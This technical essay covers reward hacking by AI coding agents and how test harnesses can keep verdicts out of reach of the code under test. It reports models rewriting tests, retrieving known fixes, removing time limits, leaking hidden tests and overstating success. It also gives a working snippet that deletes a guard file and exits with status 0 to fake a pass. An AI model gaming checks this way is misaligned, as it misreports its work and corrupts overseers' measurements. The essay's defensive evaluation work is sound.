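The examples seem to have influenced how the models hacked as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test almost every time it cheated, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without them, always changed the target. None of these hacks was an early exit, but a fine-tuning set containing a few unnoticed early exits might prime a model to exit early in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this.

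These experiments are weak evidence of how often a model will end a test run early for an ordinary user. Hu and colleagues chose problems so hard that honest solutions received almost no reward, supplied a description of the trick, and left the same flaw in every task. The copying experiments were somewhat less artificial because they tested unmodified commercial models, but they still presented hacks as approved solutions. The conditions that make early exits likely do carry over to ordinary use: hard tasks, a harness with one reusable flaw, and some exposure to the method. A filter based on that harness will not remove this exposure.

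### What evaluators report about frontier models

Evaluators have found extensive cheating by the most capable models, though the examples they describe mostly use methods other than exiting early. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests new models, describes how METR searched for hacks by OpenAI's o3. On research tasks with open-ended scores, it looked for suspiciously high results and read those runs. This did not work on tasks with a maximum score of 1, because a cheat and a correct solution score the same, so METR had another model read the outputs. A pass obtained by exiting early presents the same problem, because its score looks normal.

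METR also varied the instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The model reward hacked in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 70 percent when it was asked not to reward hack. When it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it hacked in 95 percent of runs. Telling the model not to hack worked about as poorly as in Hu and colleagues' training runs, even though nobody had deliberately taught this model to hack.

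In more recent cases, agents often find the answer instead of disabling the test. Cursor found in an audit that most reward hacking by coding agents used the public web and the repository's history, where the original fix was still available. According to Rogero, an auditing model classified 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on one benchmark as retrieved from a known fix. An agent that can look up a working solution gains little by ending the tests early, because the solution also passes a stricter harness.

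Published cheating rates vary widely between models. In tests of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, they ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11 percent, the lowest reported, and Grok had 78 percent. Cheating rates evidently depend on the scenarios as well as the model.

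These totals combine many kinds of cheating, so we can't tell from them how often a model ends a test run early. Even a low rate is a concern for a harness that scores code in bulk. If a model forced a pass in 0.8 percent of 100,000 training attempts, it would receive 800 undeserved rewards. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan similarly says that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day in everyday work, so small rates add up.

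Researchers have also documented cheating in real use. Rogero describes an analysis by the research organisation Transluce of sessions between programmers and coding agents. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 percent of the transcripts as severe. An agent that reports "all tests passed" after an early exit would count as overstating its success, whether or not it intended the exit.

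The treatment of cheating can change a measurement more than the cheating itself suggests. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

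| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| exclude them | 71 hours |
| count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR normally counts these runs as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks and gave a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

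## Keeping the verdict out of reach of the code under test

METR had to decide what to do with cheating runs after they had earned a score. A harness can prevent many of these runs from scoring if it requires evidence of completion that the code under test cannot produce by itself, and never counts a missing result as a pass.

The second rule is the easier one to follow. The bare harness for `divide` reports a pass unless the exit status gives it a reason not to. A fail-closed harness starts from "incomplete" and changes that label only when it holds a result for every check:

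```python
expected = {"quotient", "zero divisor", "small dividend"}

verdict = "incomplete"
if results.keys() == expected:
    passed = all(r == "ok" for r in results.values())
    verdict = "pass" if passed else "fail"
```

The first condition matters because Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty collection. Without it, a run that produced no results would pass.

Published benchmarks contain this mistake. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) regraded agents' work on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. They found that on one DeepSWE task, the original grader had passed five attempts whose tests had crashed.

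### Guards in the same process

The first rule is harder to satisfy, and the usual guards meet it to different degrees. One way to rank them is by how much information the code under test would need to fake a pass.

The code under test can fake an exit status of 0 without any information about the harness. Checking the exit status catches failed assertions and most crashes, but misses every early exit with status 0.

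Declaring the number of tests in advance, a method that Perl's tools made common, catches those early exits because results are missing. It misses a run that has the right number of results but from the wrong tests, and code can fake the count by printing a few "ok" lines. The SWE-bench harness reads its verdict from the test log, and according to a comment in its code, a patch could print passing lines. Houlamy and colleagues report that the harness catches such lines only if the test command also ends with an error.

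A test program deletes its premature-exit file when it reaches its end, so a leftover file indicates an early exit even if the expected output lines appear. A deleted file doesn't show that any checks ran. An early scorer in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of automatic grading, could define the function that holds HumanEval's checks without ever calling it, and such a run would still have deleted the file. To fake a normal finish, the code under test needs the file's path, which is in an environment variable.

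A list of expected test names also catches a test that someone has dropped, replaced or run twice. *ExecCritic* (2026), a system in which one model writes tests and another repairs code, requires each submission to name its tests exactly. It rejects commands that select a whole file or suite, and it records a pass only if every named test passes. But checking the names doesn't protect the outcomes, because a pytest configuration file can overwrite each outcome so that every expected name appears next to "passed".

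All these guards work against accidents, because code that exits by mistake doesn't also delete a guard file. They fail against code written to defeat them:

```python
import os

def divide(x, y):
    os.remove(os.environ["TEST_PREMATURE_EXIT_FILE"])
    os._exit(0)
```

When the test file calls this function, the process deletes the guard file and exits immediately with status 0. The harness's checks then pass as they would after a complete run.

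Giving the test file a random password to print after the last check does not help much. The password is in the memory of the process that runs `divide`, and Python code can read the variables of the functions that called it. METR has reported a model that searched the call stack in this way and found the answer the scorer had already calculated.

The later test runner in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* makes such tricks harder. Before it loads the generated code, it stores the function that writes the result. It then requires a success signal after the tests and treats a clean exit without one as a failure. It passed all 421 reference solutions and failed every cheating program tested, including some that forged the signal. The paper still describes its safeguards as "not a security boundary against adversarial code".

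### Returning values instead of verdicts

The alternative is for the test process to report what `divide` returned and for another process to check whether that value is correct. A forged report then passes only if it contains the right answers.

The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues used to confirm hacks works on this principle. It loads the solution and its helper files in an isolated subprocess without pytest, calls the function directly on the test inputs, converts each returned value and the expected one to a standard text form, and compares the two. An early exit leaves no valid value, which counts as a failure. An object whose equality method always returns true also fails, because the evaluator compares its text form instead. A pytest configuration file has no effect because the evaluator never loads it.

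The evaluator can also fail code that doesn't cheat. For example, a `divide` that returned `(3.0, 2.0)` would pass the original assertion, since Python treats 3.0 and 3 as equal, but would fail a plain text comparison. Hu and colleagues therefore also relied on their scan of the code to confirm a hack. Their results don't show how well the evaluator would withstand a model trained against it.

Houlamy and colleagues built the separation into a whole framework, SplitBench. When an agent stops working, SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh environment, leaving out test files where it can. A small program there, the adapter, runs the agent's code on the test inputs and reports the outputs. A trusted program outside, the Oracle, holds the expected answers and compares. For `divide`, the adapter could be this short:

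```python
import json, sys
from solution import divide

x, y = json.load(sys.stdin)
try:
    out = {"value": divide(x, y)}
except Exception as error:
    out = {"error": type(error).__name__}
print(json.dumps(out))
```

The judge never imports `solution.py`:

```python
def run_case(args, expected):
    child = Popen([sys.executable, "adapter.py"], stdin=PIPE,
                  stdout=PIPE, text=True, start_new_session=True)
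    try:
        text, _ = child.communicate(json.dumps(args), timeout=10)
    except TimeoutExpired:
        os.killpg(child.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
        return "timed out"
    if child.returncode != 0:
        return "crashed"
    try:
        observed = json.loads(text)
    except ValueError:
        return "incomplete"
    return "pass" if observed == expected else "wrong"
```

For the arguments `(17, 5)`, `expected` is `{"value": [3, 2]}`, because JSON encodes Python tuples as lists. If `divide` ends the process with status 0, `text` is empty and the label is "incomplete".

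The adapter has to run in a container or virtual machine that doesn't hold the answers. A separate process is not enough if it shares a disk with the judge, because `solution.py` could open the judge's file and read them. The judge also needs its own limits, because it reads whatever the code sends. In one early SplitBench conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number in the agent's output, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory.

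Houlamy and colleagues tested the design by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to get passing verdicts without solving the tasks. In half of the attempts the attacker could also read the grading code, though not the hidden answers. It completed 307 attempts and passed 64:

| Why the attempt passed | Number |
|---|---|
| the task's original tests were too weak | 47 |
| the answers were already public | 12 |
| the code faked the adapter's report | 3 |
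| the researchers made an error in converting the task | 2 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

The zero applies to the verdict but not to the container or the network controls, because the instructions ruled out attacks on those. The paper's other headline figure is that the original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks and SplitBench accepted none. This result deserves less weight, because the researchers admitted a converted task to the study only if it rejected its attacks.

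One of the 47 passes came from an early exit. A Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fix a program that crashes, and its tests check the exit status, a memory checker's result and some protected files. The attacker made the program exit before it reached the crashing code. A separate judge does not protect against this when it checks whether the program exited with 0.

Even when the judge is out of reach, a check is weak evidence if its outcome follows from the task description, such as "this call should fail". For one of the three faked reports, the agent's code kept the tests from running and wrote the report itself. Code could do the same to the adapter for `divide`. It would have to compute the quotient and remainder for `(17, 5)`, but for `(7, 0)` it would only have to guess that the expected result is `ZeroDivisionError`.

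### An outside clock and separate counts

The judge should also enforce the deadline. If the timer runs inside the test process, the code under test can catch the timeout exception, as happened in the HumanEval-derived checker, or switch the timer off. An agent with access to the test script can instead edit the script. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes one run in which Google's Gemini removed the script's time limit this way.

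An outside clock must also stop every process the code started. `subprocess.run` kills only the process it launched. If that process has started others that are stuck in `divide(7, 0)`, they keep running and take processor time from the next program, which may then miss its deadline.

In `run_case`, `start_new_session=True` puts the child and its descendants into one group, and `killpg` kills that group, but a process can leave the group by starting its own session. Bazel forbids tests from creating sessions or process groups, which is enough for cooperative code. SplitBench destroys the whole environment after each case, so a process can't survive by changing groups. A full harness should also clean up after a program exits normally, since the program can return the right answer and leave a busy process behind.

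The judge has five labels for a case: pass, wrong, crashed, timed out and incomplete. Counting each separately takes almost no effort and preserves differences that a single failure rate hides. For example, a rise in "incomplete" may be the first sign that a model in training has learned to write code that exits early.

Some runs fail because of the harness, and these need a sixth label. Bazel reserves a separate file for them, in which the faulty component writes its name and a description of what went wrong. Researchers disagree about how such runs should count:

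| Source | Timeout of the tested code | Sandbox or other infrastructure failure |
|---|---|---|
| Houlamy and colleagues | fail | no verdict |
| *ExecCritic* | no verdict | no verdict |

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) is stricter about infrastructure failures and scores an attempt zero if its sandbox crashes. Excluding crashed attempts raises the score, as excluding timeouts does, but neither excluding them nor scoring them zero counts a missing result as a pass.

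Houlamy and colleagues have the safest rule for code that may have been written to avoid a bad score. Anything that goes wrong inside the environment the code controls, including a crash, a timeout or a garbled report, counts against the code. *ExecCritic* gives a run without a verdict no influence on training, so a model could escape a penalty by timing out, much as Composer escaped one by making invalid tool calls. But caution is reasonable in *ExecCritic* because a model writes the tests, and a timeout may be the fault of the test.

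### The same runs under each design

The table applies the designs to the three checks on `divide`: `(17, 5)`, `(7, 0)` and `(4, 9)`. All the designs use an outside clock and require an exit status of 0. The first four run the test file in the same process as `divide`, and the last uses the adapter and judge above.

| Run | Status only | Count | Exit file | Names | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
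| correct function | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| hangs on a zero divisor | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| exits with 0 on a zero divisor | pass | fail | fail | fail | incomplete |
| wrong on `(4, 9)`, and an edited test file repeats check 1 instead | pass | pass | pass | fail | wrong |
| deletes the exit file, then exits with 0 | pass | fail | pass | fail | incomplete |
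| prints all three named results, deletes the file, exits with 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass | incomplete |
| returns an object that equals anything, but raises the right error | pass | pass | pass | pass | crashed |
| stores the answers to the three checks | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| correct function that also prints its arguments | pass | pass | pass | pass | incomplete |

The count and the exit file each catch something the other misses, so a harness for code written in good faith should use the exit file with either the count or a list of names. Only the separate judge rejects the two runs that attack the checks.

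It also causes the table's one false fail. The last function is correct, but it prints debugging output before the adapter's JSON, and the judge can't parse the combined output. Sending the JSON through a separate channel would fix this. The stored answers pass everywhere because the judge checks only the values the code returns, not how it computes them.

### Finding passes that no judge can reject

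*EvilGenie* was built to study cheating with stored answers. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder that also contained the test script and most of the test cases. They then compared three ways of detecting cheating. First, they held back 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and looked for code that passed the visible tests but failed these. Second, they checked whether the agent had edited or deleted test files. Third, they had models read the problem and the final code. A person reviewed the runs that these methods flagged.

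Held-out tests flagged 14 submissions. Seven were reward hacks, and three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. A deadline can make slow code look like cheating. Three more shortcuts, all by Claude Code, happened to pass every held-out test.

The check for edited files flagged six Gemini runs. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after finishing, and in the sixth it had removed the time limit. All six solutions were correct, so this check found no undeserved pass.

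The model judges did best. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. The evidence is limited because there were only 12 cases of cheating among 308 submissions, and nobody checked every submission the judges cleared. Gabor and colleagues also expect cheating to be easier to see in a short contest solution than in a large codebase.

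None of the hacks they describe was an early exit, and the ranking would probably be more lopsided if some had been. Held-out tests that run in the same flawed harness also pass an early exit, because the exit skips them too. A check for edited test files finds nothing, because the exit is in the solution. Only the judge has a fair chance of flagging a solution that consists of a call to `os._exit(0)`.

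Having a model read code does not replace running it. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judging whether programs were correct approved about 60 percent of some 70,000 that Python could not parse. Hu and colleagues found that reviewing models blocked most hacks, but that most reviewers let more through when they could see pytest's "pass". For that reason, a model checking a test verdict should not see that verdict before it judges the code.

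Protecting the verdict does not stop a model from copying solutions, so the harness also has to restrict the environment. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent once the harness blocked the web and the repository's history.

### Time and compatibility

Developers have two practical objections to all this. Stricter harnesses are slower, and they reject work that is fine.

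If starting a process for each check takes 0.05 seconds, 100,000 training attempts with ten checks each require 50,000 seconds of process starts, or about 14 hours of processor time. That takes 13 minutes when spread over 64 cores. Starting a container for each check would take far longer, so SplitBench puts tests that originally ran together into one case and builds the agent's program only once.

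Someone also has to rewrite the tests, and Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents for this. The median cost per task was about $10, and the median time was just under two hours. A second agent asked for changes in 173 of the 180 conversions. Two bad conversions still got through, including one in which a comment in the Oracle's code revealed the answer.

Compatibility is the more serious objection. Of 202 tasks, 22 did not convert, including 14 that SplitBench by design does not support. Some needed a running server or special privileges. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench cannot measure because it receives only outputs from an environment that the agent's code controls. An outside clock can enforce a generous deadline, but it is too crude for a benchmark of speed.

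On the tasks that converted, the old and new graders agreed on 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons. None of the 18 disagreements came from an error in SplitBench. In 12 of them, the agent had changed or added test files, which the old grader then ran. The figure excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because they contained a disallowed type of file link. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower agreement to 98.2 percent.

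Strictness can do much more damage when the task is vague. MBPP problems don't specify the function's name, but a harness that calls the function directly has to use a particular one. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a Qwen model solved 12.45 percent of these problems within 128 attempts, and 79.38 percent when the prompt supplied the name. The model wrote new answers for the second test, but a gap that large must come mostly from the names.

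These false fails are easier to find than false passes. A harness author can run the reference solutions and see which ones fail, as both studies did. A false pass looks like any other pass, and a training run will reinforce it. This is a reason to accept some incompatibility in training and in public benchmarks, where nobody reads most of the code. For programmers testing their own work, who have no incentive to fake a pass, an exit file and a list of names are probably enough.

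The verdict can also be partly separated from the code under test. Many DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that old features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the original test runner's report on the regression tests and judges only the new feature by its returned values. An agent can forge that report, but it must still pass the check on the new feature.

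A harness can also save time by running the fast, fail-closed tests on every program and the strict tests only on those that pass. If 5 percent of the 100,000 attempts pass, the time spent starting processes falls from 14 hours to about 42 minutes. The strict tests recheck every false pass, but correct programs that the fast tests rejected stay rejected.
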